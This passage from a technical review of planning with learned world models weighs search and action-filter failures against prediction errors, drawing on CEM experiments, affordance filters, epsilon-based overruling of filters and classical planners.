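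A planner can also start from a policy that makes some actions more likely than others. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that examines at most d/π states before it finds a solution, where d is the solution's depth in the search tree and π is the probability that the policy gives to the whole sequence of actions. If each of the five needed actions has probability 1/2, the limit is below 200 states. If one of them has probability 0.01 instead, the limit is still below 10,000, but if one has probability zero, there is no limit.

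Methods such as CEM adjust the probabilities as they search. Soh and Lim show that a planner can handle long plans if its chance of proposing a valid one grows by a constant factor each round. In the eight-skill example, the chance starts at 1 in 32,768, so fifteen doublings would bring it to 1. But if the planner starts without a needed action, the chance is zero and doubling it has no effect, unless something outside the search restores the action.

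Replanning can help a planner recover from errors. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that a planner on PointMaze, a navigation task, reached its goal in about 90% of episodes when it could replan. In one setting, its scoring had passed over more than a third of the successful plans among its candidates. This was an error of choice rather than omission, since the candidates included those plans.

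Whether replanning also helps with an omission depends on why the filter made the error. A fixed rule against moving red off green will exclude the move every time the arm replans. A language model that lists the possible actions again at each call might omit the move once and include it the next time. If it omits the move 10% of the time, independently at each call, the chance of three omissions in a row is one in a thousand.

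## The view that world-model errors matter more

An exact model isolates the effect of the action set, but planners outside a simulator have to use learned models, which make mistakes. On the view that world-model errors matter more, a missing action can ruin a plan but rarely causes a real planner to fail. More often, the search finds a workable plan, but the planner passes over it because a wrong prediction makes another plan look better. The main argument for this view is that the harder a planner searches, the more likely it is to find the model's mistakes.

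### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a robot arm can choose among many plans that would all end 10 cm from the goal. Its model predicts each plan's final distance with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 cm. The planner picks the plan with the smallest predicted distance, which is the one whose distance the model underestimates most. The arm always ends 10 cm away, but the chosen plan's predicted distance averages 6.9 cm when there are 10 plans, 5.0 cm when there are 100, and 3.5 cm when there are 1,000.

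Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, restates it for world models: even a model that is unbiased for every candidate overestimates the one the planner selects.

So far the arm has lost nothing, because its plans were all equally bad. If we add one plan that ends only 4 cm from the goal, the planner picks it about 90% of the time when there are 10 poor plans alongside it, but only 41% of the time when there are 1,000. With an exact model, adding poor plans could never make the planner less likely to pick the good one.

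Only the part of a world model's error that differs between candidate plans can change which plan the planner chooses. If the model predicts that every plan ends 5 cm closer to the goal than it really does, the order of the plans stays the same.

Jia and colleagues put this into a formula. They write the cost that the planner computes for a plan a as

$$c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a)$$

where c_real(a) is the cost of the outcome that really follows and ε(a) is the effect of the prediction error. The planner carries out â, the candidate with the lowest c. Its expected loss, compared with the best of the N candidates, is then bounded by

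$$\mathbb{E}\,c_{\text{real}}(\hat a) - \min_a c_{\text{real}}(a) \;\le\; 2\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$$

where σ is the scale of the errors. The proof is short. The chosen plan has a predicted cost no higher than that of the truly best candidate, so its real cost can exceed the best one by at most the difference between their two errors. The largest of N such errors averages at most σ√(2 log N). The same limit applies to the most negative one, hence the factor of 2.

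The bound is 6.8σ for 300 candidates and 8.5σ for 9,000, so the possible loss grows slowly with the number of candidates but in direct proportion to the model's errors. Halving σ halves the bound. To get the same reduction by considering fewer candidates, a planner with 9,000 would have to drop all but about 10 of them.

The bound does not account for the possibility that a larger search will find a better best candidate. It also assumes the candidates are fixed independently of the errors. CEM violates this assumption because the errors influence where it samples next. Jia and colleagues treat the formula as a source of predictions to test, not as a guarantee for CEM.

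### Planners that exploit their models

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model from experience and uses it to choose actions. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) and Janner and colleagues (2019) wrote about model exploitation, in which such an agent finds behaviour that does well in its model but badly in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the term a formal definition: a model is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that when the agent can choose among all policies, including those that change over time, a model that blurs some differences between policies must also reverse the order of at least one pair, unless it rates every policy the same. The theorem doesn't show how often a planner will choose from a reversed pair.

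A related problem is objective mismatch, a term that *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 2020 paper by Lambert and colleagues. Developers train a model to predict the next state, but they want to use it to make good decisions. Its predictions can therefore improve without leading to better decisions.

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) documents a planner exploiting its model in AntMaze, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. The planner adjusted its action sequences in small steps, each in the direction that lowered the predicted distance to the goal. Over the first 10 steps, the real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling, and the gap between the two had grown to 16.7.

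The same model was still somewhat useful for comparing plans. Given eight action sequences recorded from earlier behaviour, it picked the best one 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Given eight sequences that the planner had optimized, it picked the best one only 12% of the time, about the same as chance. So the search had moved to plans that the model could no longer compare reliably.

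In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how often wrong predictions lead the planner to a poor choice. In each of several hundred situations, they saved 128 of CEM's final candidates, ran them all in the simulator and checked which one the planner would have chosen had it known the true outcomes. Wrong predictions caused a poor choice in 28% to 94% of situations, depending on the model and task. The cost function was responsible in 0% to 20%, and in every pairing of model and task it caused fewer poor choices than wrong predictions did.

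This is strong evidence that predictions are a bigger problem than the cost function. It is weaker evidence that they are a bigger problem than the search, because Lu and colleagues judged each choice against the best saved candidate. Their measure therefore missed any cases where CEM never found a good plan.

They also compared two ways of using extra computation on PushT, a task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position. With one copy of the model and the usual number of candidates, the planner succeeded in 89.6% of trials. Combining the scores of three separately trained copies raised this to 92.0%. Giving one copy three times as many candidates took the same number of model calls but left the success rate about the same, at 89.3%. The difference is small, but in this test the extra calls helped more when used to improve the scoring than to widen the search.

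### Testing planners with a known solution

The November 2026 study by Jia and colleagues applies their test for search and scoring failures to tasks with known solutions. They take a short stretch of a recorded demonstration, usually 30 simulator steps, replay its actions and use the final image as the planner's goal, so the recorded actions are sure to solve the task. The planner never sees these actions. When it fails, they call it a search failure if the planner's cost function rates the recorded actions better than every candidate it tried, and a scoring failure otherwise.

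In most of the study, the world models are DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which predict numerical features of the camera image rather than the image itself. The cost is mainly the squared distance between the predicted features and those of the goal image. Jia and colleagues also compute this cost using the image of the state the simulator actually reaches. If the cost separates good plans from bad ones on real outcomes but not on predicted ones, the problem is in the predictions.

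A larger search might still have missed the solution in a case labeled a search failure, and the search may also have been poor in a case labeled a scoring failure.

### Where wrong predictions were the problem

Metaworld is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects. CEM solved 45 of 112 short tasks with DINO-WM. A task counted as solved if both the object and the hand ended within 5 cm of their goals. None of the 67 failures with DINO-WM was a search failure, nor were any of the 85 failures with JEPA-WM.

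Jia and colleagues found that the cost function separated successes from failures well when it scored real outcomes, but barely better than chance when it scored predicted ones. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.94 on real outcomes and 0.54 on predicted ones, where 0.5 is chance. The known solution, whose real cost is zero, had a median predicted cost of 0.58. The plan with the lowest predicted cost that CEM found had a median predicted cost of 0.32 and a median real cost of 0.63. In one task, the model predicted that CEM's plan would swing a door open, but the door stayed half shut.

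A larger search didn't fix this. With four times as many samples per round, the predicted cost of the best plan fell on 108 of the 112 tasks with each model, but the number of tasks solved went from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, a rise that could be due to chance. A smaller search didn't help either. On 28 development tasks, cutting the samples to a tenth reduced the number that CEM solved with DINO-WM from 13 to 9, and all the failures were still scoring failures. So the optimizer's curse isn't a reason to search less, since a few hundred candidates were already enough to find one that the model overrated.

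The best evidence for this view comes from an experiment that held the candidates fixed. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, the researchers retrieved the 30 stretches of demonstration whose hand positions at the start and end best matched the task. They then compared several ways of using them:

| Use of the 30 demonstrations | Tasks solved, DINO-WM | Tasks solved, JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the one with the lowest predicted cost | 84 | 87 |
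| Carry out the average of all 30, with no model | 127 | 127 |
| Carry out the one with the lowest cost on real outcomes | 134 | 135 |
| At least one of the 30 works | 159 | 159 |

The planner's candidates included a working plan in 159 tasks, but wrong predictions led it to choose a different plan in nearly half of them. Better candidates would not have helped much here. Averaging does well because the demonstrations vary around a common solution, so their differences largely cancel out, although any error that all 30 share remains.

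The figure of 127 depends on knowing where the hand should end up. With demonstrations retrieved by starting position alone, averaging solved only 13 tasks. Averaging is therefore a poor general substitute for a world model, but this doesn't undermine the comparison in the table, because every method there used the same 30 demonstrations.

The diagnosis was the same in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, for two models trained on data from real robots, a version of DINO-WM and the larger V-JEPA-2-AC. CEM solved 75 of 90 tasks with the first model and 80 with the second, and all 25 failures were scoring failures. Averaging demonstrations solved 88. But the tasks were easy. Only 9 required moving the object more than 1 cm, and an arm that stood still solved 69. Copying the nearest demonstration also solved 88, so these results give no reason to prefer averaging.

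RoboCasa provides a direct test of whether better predictions help. Jia and colleagues retrained the predictors on half of the kitchen demonstrations, then used the retrained predictors to plan tasks from the other half. With the same search, CEM's successes rose from 75 to 82 with DINO-WM and from 80 to 84 with V-JEPA-2-AC. These gains are modest, but there was little room for larger ones.

### Where the search was the problem

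On PushT, the same method gave nearly the opposite result. In 96 episodes that neither model had trained on, CEM failed 34 times with DINO-WM and 28 times with JEPA-WM. In 29 and 23 of these failures, respectively, the model scored the known solution better than every candidate CEM had tried, so the model could rank a good plan correctly but CEM hadn't found one. On a separate set of 64 tasks, the researchers ran 900 of CEM's candidates per task in the simulator. Picking the best candidate each time would have rescued only 3 of the 20 failures.

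They then added 100 retrieved demonstrations to CEM's final candidates and left the model and the cost function unchanged. This took about 1% more model calls. With DINO-WM, the planner now succeeded in 78 of the 96 episodes instead of 62, and with JEPA-WM in 82 instead of 68. All 30 repaired failures were search failures. Quadrupling the number of random samples gave only 70 successes with each model. So which plans the planner considered mattered much more than how many, as we would expect if the action set matters most.

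On Wall, an agent must cross a room through the only door in a dividing wall. CEM solved 39 of 64 tasks, and its plans often left the agent on its starting side. Jia and colleagues wrote a path through the door for each task, and in 19 of the 25 failures this path scored better than the best candidate in CEM's final round. When they included demonstrations among CEM's first samples, called a warm start, it solved 59 tasks. Averaging the demonstrations solved only 3, because they go through the door at different moments and their average misses it.

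| Environment | Search failures, as a share of all failures | Tasks solved from a warm start | Tasks solved by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (96 tasks) | 29 of 34; 23 of 28 | 80; 79 | 44 |
| Wall (64 tasks) | 19 of 25 | 59 | 3 |
| Metaworld (168 tasks) | 0 of 67; 0 of 85 (on the earlier 112 tasks) | 100; 102 | 127 |
| RoboCasa (90 tasks) | 0 of 15; 0 of 10 | 77; 77 | 88 |

Where a cell has two results, they are for the two world models. The search failures all come from two simple tasks on a flat surface, so it is unclear how common they are in harder settings. Other work supports the finding for PushT. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, widening the search from 5 rounds of 64 samples to 30 rounds of 300 raised the success rate of a single JEPA-WM plan from 12.5% to 67.4%. *IMWM* (2026) reports search failures even when the true environment replaces the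 learned predictor.

### Making only the model worse

PushT and Metaworld differ in many ways besides model accuracy, so comparing them can't show that accuracy determines the type of failure. Jia and colleagues therefore kept the PushT tasks and the planner fixed and degraded only the model, by rounding its predictor's weights to fewer and fewer bits.

At full precision, CEM with DINO-WM failed on 9 of 32 development tasks, and 7 of these were search failures. At 6 bits it failed on 15, of which 3 were search failures and 12 were scoring failures. At 4 bits it failed on all 32, with 29 scoring failures. The rounding affected JEPA-WM less, but by 4 bits most of its failures were scoring failures too, and at 3 bits all of them were.

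The best use of demonstrations also changed with the model's precision. On 96 new episodes, the warm start with DINO-WM solved 86 at full precision, 44 at 5 bits and none at 3 bits. Averaging, which doesn't use the model, solved 53 at every precision. This is good causal evidence that the model's accuracy can determine which kind of failure dominates, even on a single task.

A more distant goal can have a similar effect, probably because errors build up over a longer prediction. Moving the PushT goal from 30 to 60 steps away raised the share of DINO-WM failures that were scoring failures from 3 of 20 to 13 of 25. With JEPA-WM, however, 18 of 19 failures were still search failures.

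### Bad scores from good predictions

Some scoring failures come from the cost rather than the world model. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's predictions with the real outcomes and measured how well the cost's ranking of the candidates matched their physical distance from the goal. The rank correlation rose from 0.464 to 0.975 on Reacher, a task with a jointed arm, and from 0.193 to 0.631 on PushT. On Cube, in which an arm moves a block, it stayed near zero even with real outcomes, because the distance between image features didn't reflect where the block was.

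Scoring plans by their distance from the goal also works badly when the goal is further away than the planner looks ahead. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested planners that look five steps ahead. When the target moved from five to twenty steps away, success with the real simulator as the model fell from 92% to 41%, about the same as the learned model's 40% at twenty steps. Distance can mislead the planner because a useful move, such as reaching around an object to grasp it, may at first take the arm further from the target. Making the predictor 81 times larger didn't extend the range over which it could rank actions reliably. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a navigation task where success fell from 94% to 26% for distant goals.

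Some planners avoid this problem by adding a value function, which estimates the reward after the last predicted step. But a value function also has errors that the search can exploit. Chang and colleagues added the same search procedure to two similar learning agents. It helped one and harmed the other, although their world models were about equally accurate. The researchers attribute the harm to the value function, which overestimated the actions that the search selected. Taking the lowest of several value estimates largely solved the problem. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to errors anywhere in the score, not only those from the world model.

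### Which limit applies when

Whether search or prediction limits the planner more depends on how much the errors vary between candidate plans, compared with the real difference between good and bad plans. If the errors vary little, the planner will choose a good plan if the search finds one, so most of its failures come from the search. If they vary a lot, the planner will often reject good plans it has already found, and better predictions or a better cost function will help more than better candidates. In these studies, search was the main limit for accurate models on short, simple tasks, while prediction was the main limit on Metaworld and RoboCasa, where the models were less reliable. Prediction is therefore a plausible bottleneck for many current robots, but not for all of them.

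None of this tests an affordance filter directly. Jia and colleagues changed the proposals (the plans that CEM started from or had available at the end), and no part of their planner gave an action zero probability. In their search failures, a good plan was unlikely to come up, and more samples fixed some of these failures. If a mask had excluded a necessary action, the result could also have counted as a search failure in the same test, but no number of samples would have fixed it.

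Their results suggest when correcting such a mask would be worthwhile. On PushT, the planner often chose the added demonstrations and succeeded with them. On the 112 Metaworld tasks, it chose a demonstration only once with DINO-WM and never with JEPA-WM, although many would have worked. Restoring a missing action would be just as useless there unless the model also ranked the good plans that used it highly.

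## The view that filters help if they can be overruled

Supporters of filters that can be overruled accept that a filter can help a long search fit within its budget, and that one wrong exclusion can leave the search with no real chance of success. They want the filter to influence how soon the planner tries an action, but still leave every action some chance of being tried.

### Affordances as planning knowledge in Minecraft

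In *Affordance-Aware Planning* (2014), Abel, Barth-Maron and colleagues gave a planner advice about which actions to consider in Minecraft, a game in which players place and destroy blocks. Each piece of advice, which they call an affordance, links a condition and a type of goal to a short list of actions. For example, if the agent is near a trench and its goal is to reach a location, the list contains placing a block and jumping. The planner merges the lists from all affordances that apply and ignores every other action. These affordances go beyond Gibson's sense of the word because the lists depend on the goal, which makes them partly forecasts of what will be useful.

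The planner had an exact model of the game, including a 30% chance that a move would go in a different, random direction. The researchers wrote five affordances by hand and counted Bellman updates, each of which recalculates the value of one state from the values of the states that can follow it. Across seven tasks, the affordances cut the number of updates in value iteration by a factor of 17 to about 1,900. In the task that needed the most updates, the number fell from 1,439,883 to 904. The factor was 4.5 to 184 for real-time dynamic programming, which saves effort even without a filter because it updates only the states it meets in simulated runs.

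The agent could also learn affordances from 1,000 small worlds with known solutions by counting how often each action was optimal when a given condition held. In new worlds, the learned affordances saved 39% to 53% of the updates, and the hand-written ones saved 78% to 89%. The resulting plans were about equally good.

In principle, this planner can overrule its affordances, because it draws each list of actions at random and any action can turn up eventually. But the hand-written affordances, which saved the most work, always produced the same lists, so the planner could never try the actions they left out. The learned affordances may have had a similar problem, because an action that was never optimal in the training worlds has a count of zero, and the planner would never draw it unless the researchers added something to the count. The experiments are good evidence that an accurate filter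 saves a lot of work even with an exact model, but they don't test whether a planner can recover from an inaccurate filter.

### Less data or fewer choices

Khetarpal and colleagues analysed the costs and benefits of a smaller action set in their 2020 paper. They first bounded the loss from planning with the intended outcomes of actions instead of the true ones:

$$\max_s\left|V^*(s)-V^{\pi_I}(s)\right| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

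V*(s) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards from state s. π_I is the policy that would be optimal if every action had its intended outcome, and V^{π_I}(s) is that policy's true expected total from s. The maximum gives the largest loss over all states. R_max and γ are defined as before, and ε is the largest gap between an intended and a true distribution over next states. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice because a wrong next state can affect all later rewards, and the agent can make such an error at every step. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 180ε R_max. Since no agent can lose more than 10 R_max, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.056.

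If the agent also has to learn its model from n samples, the bound on its loss is twice this amount plus a sampling term, the same as the bound given earlier for single-step actions in the 2021 paper.

A smaller action set shrinks the sampling term by reducing both |AF|, the number of afforded pairs, and |Π|, the number of candidate policies. With 361 states and four actions in each, there are 1,444 pairs and at most 4³⁶¹ policies. A filter that keeps two actions per state leaves 722 pairs and at most 2³⁶¹ policies. For a bound that holds with 95% probability, this reduces the sampling term by 29%. Without the filter, the agent would need almost twice as much data to get the same reduction.

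Neither part of the bound measures how much worse the agent does when the filter excludes a good action. With accurate intents and unlimited data, the bound goes to zero even if the filter has removed the only action that leads to the goal. The bound is therefore reliable only for filters that keep a good plan available.

The gridworld experiments show that excluding good actions can make plans worse. In one, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right, and each move fails with a fixed probability. Khetarpal and colleagues made the filter stricter by requiring a closer match between an action's intended and actual outcomes. When the filter admitted every action, the plans were close to optimal. Stricter filters generally produced worse plans, but plan quality didn't fall steadily, because the intended outcomes were more accurate for the remaining actions.

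In another experiment, on a 19-by-19 grid, the agent had to learn how reliable each action was from between 25 and 200 recorded trajectories of ten random moves each. In this range, a moderately strict filter led to the best plans. The smallest dataset had only 250 moves for up to 1,444 state-action pairs, so most of an unfiltered model would have been guesswork. With more data, a more permissive filter became better. This is an argument against permanent exclusions, since a filter that suits a poorly trained model will be too strict once the model improves.

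A filter can also make the model's task easier. In a continuous world with a wall down the middle, the researchers trained some models on all moves and others only on moves that a learned filter classified as achievable. They then tested the models on a step to the left that was longer than any in training. Only one of the five models trained on all moves predicted it well, but all five models with a filter gave reasonable predictions. The filtered models didn't need to learn what happens when the agent walks into the wall.

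With an exact model, these benefits for learning disappear and the filter only saves computation. In the 2020 experiments, value iteration finished sooner with affordances on grids 7 to 25 cells wide, most clearly on those wider than 15. Value iteration gains less from a filter than a search over action sequences does, because halving the number of state-action pairs only roughly halves the work of each pass.

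### Giving excluded actions a small probability

The February 2026 paper proposes a remedy for omissions. At each step, the planner of Khetarpal and colleagues overrules the filter with probability ε and draws one of the excluded actions. If the filter admits k of n actions, the probability of drawing action a is

$$P(a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{k} & \text{if the filter admits } a\\[2ex]\dfrac{\varepsilon}{n-k} & \text{if the filter excludes } a\end{cases}$$

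From here on, ε is the probability of overruling the filter, not the tolerance in the definition of an affordance. Setting ε to 0 gives the original filter, and setting it to (n − k)/n makes all actions equally likely, as if there were no filter.

In the example with 20 skills, the filter admits four and the only solution has five steps. With ε = 0.2, each admitted skill has a probability of 0.8/4 = 0.2 and each excluded skill has a probability of 0.2/16 = 0.0125. If the filter omits a skill that the solution needs once, a trial succeeds with probability 0.2⁴ × 0.0125 = 0.00002, so the planner needs 50,000 trials on average instead of infinitely many.

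When the filter is right, the correction lowers the probability of success to 0.2⁵, which raises the average from 1,024 trials to 3,125. The correction also helps less against several errors. If the filter omits the skill that the solution uses twice, the planner has to overrule the filter twice in the same trial, and the average rises to 800,000.

If m of the L steps in the solution need an excluded action, the best value of ε is m/L. For a five-step solution, 0.2 is therefore ideal if one step needs an excluded action, but the ideal value is 0.4 if two steps do and 0 if the filter is correct. The designer of a planner usually doesn't know m in advance.

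### An adaptive version

Khetarpal and colleagues avoid having to choose ε by varying it between trials. Before each trial, the planner draws a whole number j between 0 and 2L + 2, with equal probability, and sets ε to j/(2L + 2) for that trial. With L = 5, there are 13 possible values, spaced 1/12 apart. The authors prove that the average number of trials for a task is at most

$$e\,(2L+3)$$

times the average with the best fixed ε for that task, where e ≈ 2.718.

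The factor 2L + 3 arises because the planner picks among that many values of ε, so it uses any given one in only 1 of every 2L + 3 trials on average. The factor e covers cases where the best ε lies between two available values. If the best ε is at most 1/2, the proof uses the next available value above it. This doesn't make excluded actions any less likely, and it lowers the probability of each admitted action by a factor of at most 1 + 1/L. Over L steps, the probability of a sequence therefore falls by a factor of at most (1 + 1/L)^L, which is less than e. If the best ε is above 1/2, the proof rounds down instead, and admitted and excluded actions swap roles.

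For five steps, the guaranteed factor is about 35. With one omission, the guaranteed upper limit is therefore about 1.77 million trials, more than half of the 3.2 million needed without a filter. The actual average in this example is only about 135,000. The limit is much higher because the proof includes only the successes from one of the 13 values of ε, although several others work almost as well.

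| How the planner uses the filter | Average trials, correct filter | Success with 2,000 trials, correct filter | Average trials, one omission | Success with 2,000 trials, one omission | Success with 100,000 trials, one omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute exclusion | 1,024 | 86% | infinite | 0% | 0% |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,125 | 47% | 50,000 | 3.9% | 86% |
| Adaptive ε | 5,250 | 32% | 135,000 | 1.5% | 52% |
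| No filter | 3,200,000 | 0.06% | 3,200,000 | 0.06% | 3.1% |

With 100,000 trials, the correction is clearly worthwhile. It barely lowers the chance of success if the filter is right, and it lets the planner find the solution 86% of the time if a needed skill is missing. With 2,000 trials, it raises the chance of success by only 3.9 percentage points if the skill is missing, but lowers it by 39 points if the filter is right. A planner with this budget would do better to trust the filter completely unless the chance of an omission were above 91%.

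A smaller ε adds fewer trials when the filter is correct. With ε = 0.01, the average rises only to 1,077 trials for a correct filter and is about 426,000 for a filter with one omission. But with a budget of 2,000 trials, even this small correction helps only if the chance of an omission is above roughly 75%.

The correction makes an impossible search possible, but it doesn't help a planner with a small fixed budget much. That weakens it as an answer to the Google DeepMind stacking illustration, where the failures occurred mainly under small budgets. The paper's experiments also didn't include the corrected planner, so its support for the correction is purely mathematical.

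With a larger budget, a planner can do better by waiting before it overrules the filter. In the 20-skill example, it could use absolute exclusion for the first 10,000 trials, which almost always find the solution if the filter is correct, and switch to ε = 0.2 if they all fail. With 100,000 trials in total, this strategy finds the solution 83% of the time despite the omission, and makes almost no difference when the filter is correct.

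### Search guided by a policy

Drawing whole sequences blindly is wasteful, so a better search might be able to overrule the filter with less computation. The tree search of Orseau and colleagues examines states in order of depth divided by path probability, which gives its limit of d/π states. The rule needs to include depth because a search that always took the most probable path could follow an endless branch with probability 1/2 and never try a solution with probability 1/4.

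For the corrected filter with one omission, the limit is about 5/0.00002 = 250,000 states. Blind search makes about as many predictions on average, in 50,000 five-step trials, but the tree search's figure is a firm limit. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) adds a lower bound, which is roughly 2,000 states in this example. The tree search might search far fewer states than its upper limit, but a low path probability still means searching many. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses the same upper bound for problem solving with a limited number of language-model queries, which resembles the budget in the block experiments.

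Orseau and colleagues also discuss how to protect the search from a policy that gives a needed action a probability near zero. One option is to mix two policies at the level of whole plans, such as by giving half the weight to the filter and half to a uniform policy. The guaranteed limit is then at most twice that of the better policy. This works well if the filter is entirely right or useless. But in the 20-skill example, the filter is wrong about only one step, and blind search with this mixture would take 6.4 million trials on average.

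The other option is to mix the policies at each step, as the corrected filter does. The planner can then follow the filter for four steps and overrule it for one. But with a fixed ε, the slowdown grows with the length of the plan. When ε = 0.2, search with a correct filter is about 3 times slower over five steps and 70,000 times slower over 50. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest lowering ε as the sequence gets longer. With one version of their schedule, search with a correct filter is only 51 times slower for a 50-step plan.

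Researchers tested mixing a uniform policy into a neural network's policy on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. At each step, they gave 1% of the probability to a uniform choice among the four moves. The tree search solved every level with or without this change, but the total number of states examined fell from 6.6 million to 5.0 million. With the change, the search examined more states on easy levels and fewer on the hardest ones. A uniform policy alone, with a limit of 100,000 states per level, solved only 88 levels, so the search's success depended mostly on the network. The network didn't exclude any moves outright, so the result is evidence for raising very low probabilities and only indirect evidence about probabilities of zero.

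### A test with missing subgoals

*Hybrid Search for Efficient Planning with Completeness Guarantees* (Kujanpää, Pajarinen and Ilin, 2023) provides a more direct test. Its planner, HIPS, uses a network trained on demonstrations to propose subgoals, each of which takes several moves to reach. The search considers only these subgoals, so it can fail on a solvable puzzle if the network doesn't propose the right ones. A modified version, HIPS-ε, also considers every individual move. It gives the individual moves a total weight of ε and the subgoals a total weight of 1 − ε. In the main experiments, the planner used the puzzles' true rules, so its world model was exact.

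| Puzzle | Actions in the search | Solved within 200 expanded states | Solved with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Single moves only | 16.2% | 100% |
| Sokoban | Subgoals only | 91.6% | 97.9% |
| Sokoban | Both | 93.1% | 100% |
| Sliding tiles | Single moves only | 0.0% | 100% |
| Sliding tiles | Subgoals only | 86.3% | 95.0% |
| Sliding tiles | Both | 93.8% | 100% |

The results support both parts of the view. The subgoals made it practical to solve the puzzles within 200 states, and the single moves made it possible to solve those that the subgoals alone never could. The advantage of HIPS-ε over HIPS was larger when the researchers changed Box-World, a puzzle about keys and locks, so that it no longer matched the training examples. HIPS then solved about 66% of the puzzles, down from over 99%, while HIPS-ε still solved all of them.

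Adding the single moves also made the search faster on some puzzles that HIPS could already solve. For the sliding tiles, the average number of expanded states on those puzzles fell from 108.9 to 95.6. In the 20-skill example, extra actions can only slow down a planner with a correct filter, because there is just one solution. Here, the single moves probably let the search find shorter routes that the subgoals had missed.

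The researchers picked the best ε for each puzzle, so the results are somewhat flattering. The best values were 0.001 for the original Box-World and 0.00001 for the sliding tiles. For Sokoban, it worked best to use single moves only after the search had run out of subgoals. Small values did well because the network was usually right, and larger values worked better on the altered Box-World. In the worst case, however, finding a solution of N single moves can require searching a number of states proportional to 1/ε^N. And if the network can keep proposing new subgoals forever, a planner that waits for them to run out never tries single moves.

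The guarantee of finding a solution also depends on the model's accuracy. Kujanpää and colleagues point out that HIPS-ε can miss a solution if a learned model predicts the wrong result for a move.

### Filters that only change the order

Classical planners have used a similar approach without probabilities. *The FF Planning System* (2011) describes a filter that keeps only "helpful" actions, which come from a quick solution to a simplified version of the problem. The paper also gives a small example in which this filter removes every solution. In it, a missing goal can be achieved directly or by a longer route that needs a preparatory action first. The filter keeps the direct action and drops the preparatory one, although only the longer route solves the whole problem.

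The paper then describes a safer filter that provably keeps the first action of every optimal solution. But in all the test domains written in STRIPS, it admitted every applicable action, so it did not reduce the search. This is a good practical argument for filters that can be overruled, since a useful filter will sometimes be wrong and a filter may have to exclude nothing to guarantee that it omits no needed action.

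*The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) treats helpful actions as a preference instead of a filter. The planner keeps one list of all the states it could examine next and another of only those that a preferred action leads to. The second list is shorter, so the planner usually examines its states much earlier. The other states stay on the first list, where the planner can still reach them. If it alternates between the lists, at least half of its effort goes to the preferred states, so when the filter is right, the search takes at most about twice the effort it would take with the filter alone. A robot can likewise rank grasps instead of discarding the doubtful ones.

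### Planning when the preconditions are uncertain

So far, the planner has either admitted an action or made it less likely. It can also record why an action is in doubt. *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) does this with an extended version of STRIPS in which each action has both known and possible preconditions. In one of its test problems, an agent may or may not need a bridge to get from one place to another. An action's effects can be uncertain in the same way.

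Their planner, DeFault, keeps an action available even when it might have a precondition that isn't met. It first assumes that the action works, and it keeps track of the assumptions that would make the plan fail. Each combination of answers to the open questions about the domain is one interpretation of it, so ten yes-or-no questions give 1,024 interpretations. A plan that depends on one doubtful assumption fails in half of them, and a plan that depends on two separate ones fails in three quarters. DeFault estimates how many interpretations each plan fails in, and uses the estimates to choose between plans that look about equally long.

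An agent called Goalie then carries out the plan and learns from the results. If an action changes the state while a possible precondition is unmet, Goalie rules out that precondition. If nothing changes, the action may have failed because of an unmet precondition or succeeded without a visible effect, and Goalie keeps both explanations open. It makes a new plan once it is sure that the current one has failed or that the next action will fail. Unlike a fixed filter, Goalie can therefore discover that a suspected obstacle isn't real.

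Reasoning about all these possibilities uses up computing time. With a limit of 20 minutes per problem, an optimistic version of DeFault that ignored the uncertainty solved 1,751 problems, while the versions that took it into account solved between 1,005 and 1,081. The more careful versions usually produced better plans. One of these versions counted the single assumptions that could each ruin the plan. Its plan worked in more interpretations than the optimistic version's in 629 cases, and in fewer in 155. With this version, Goalie also tended to take fewer actions on the longer problems and to replan less often. But on problems that took more than 10 seconds, the optimistic version was sometimes up to ten times faster.

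Goalie tests uncertain judgements by acting in the environment, which isn't always acceptable. In the bridge problem, some bridges may have a troll underneath that takes all the treasure the agent has collected. A planner with an exact model can try such an action in simulation and lose only computing time. If a safety rule excludes the action, the planner may still simulate it, but nothing in this section justifies letting a robot overrule the rule when it acts. The case for overruling a filter is strongest when the filter excludes an action as impossible or unhelpful, because a trial in an exact model can show that the filter was wrong.

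## Whether planners with exact dynamics still fail for want of search

Giving a planner an exact model should remove most of its failures if wrong predictions cause them, but leave most in place if the choice of actions to try matters more. The Google DeepMind stacking illustration can't show which is the case, because its planner had an exact model throughout. A direct test has to replace a learned model with an exact one and change nothing else in the planner.

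### Swapping in the true dynamics

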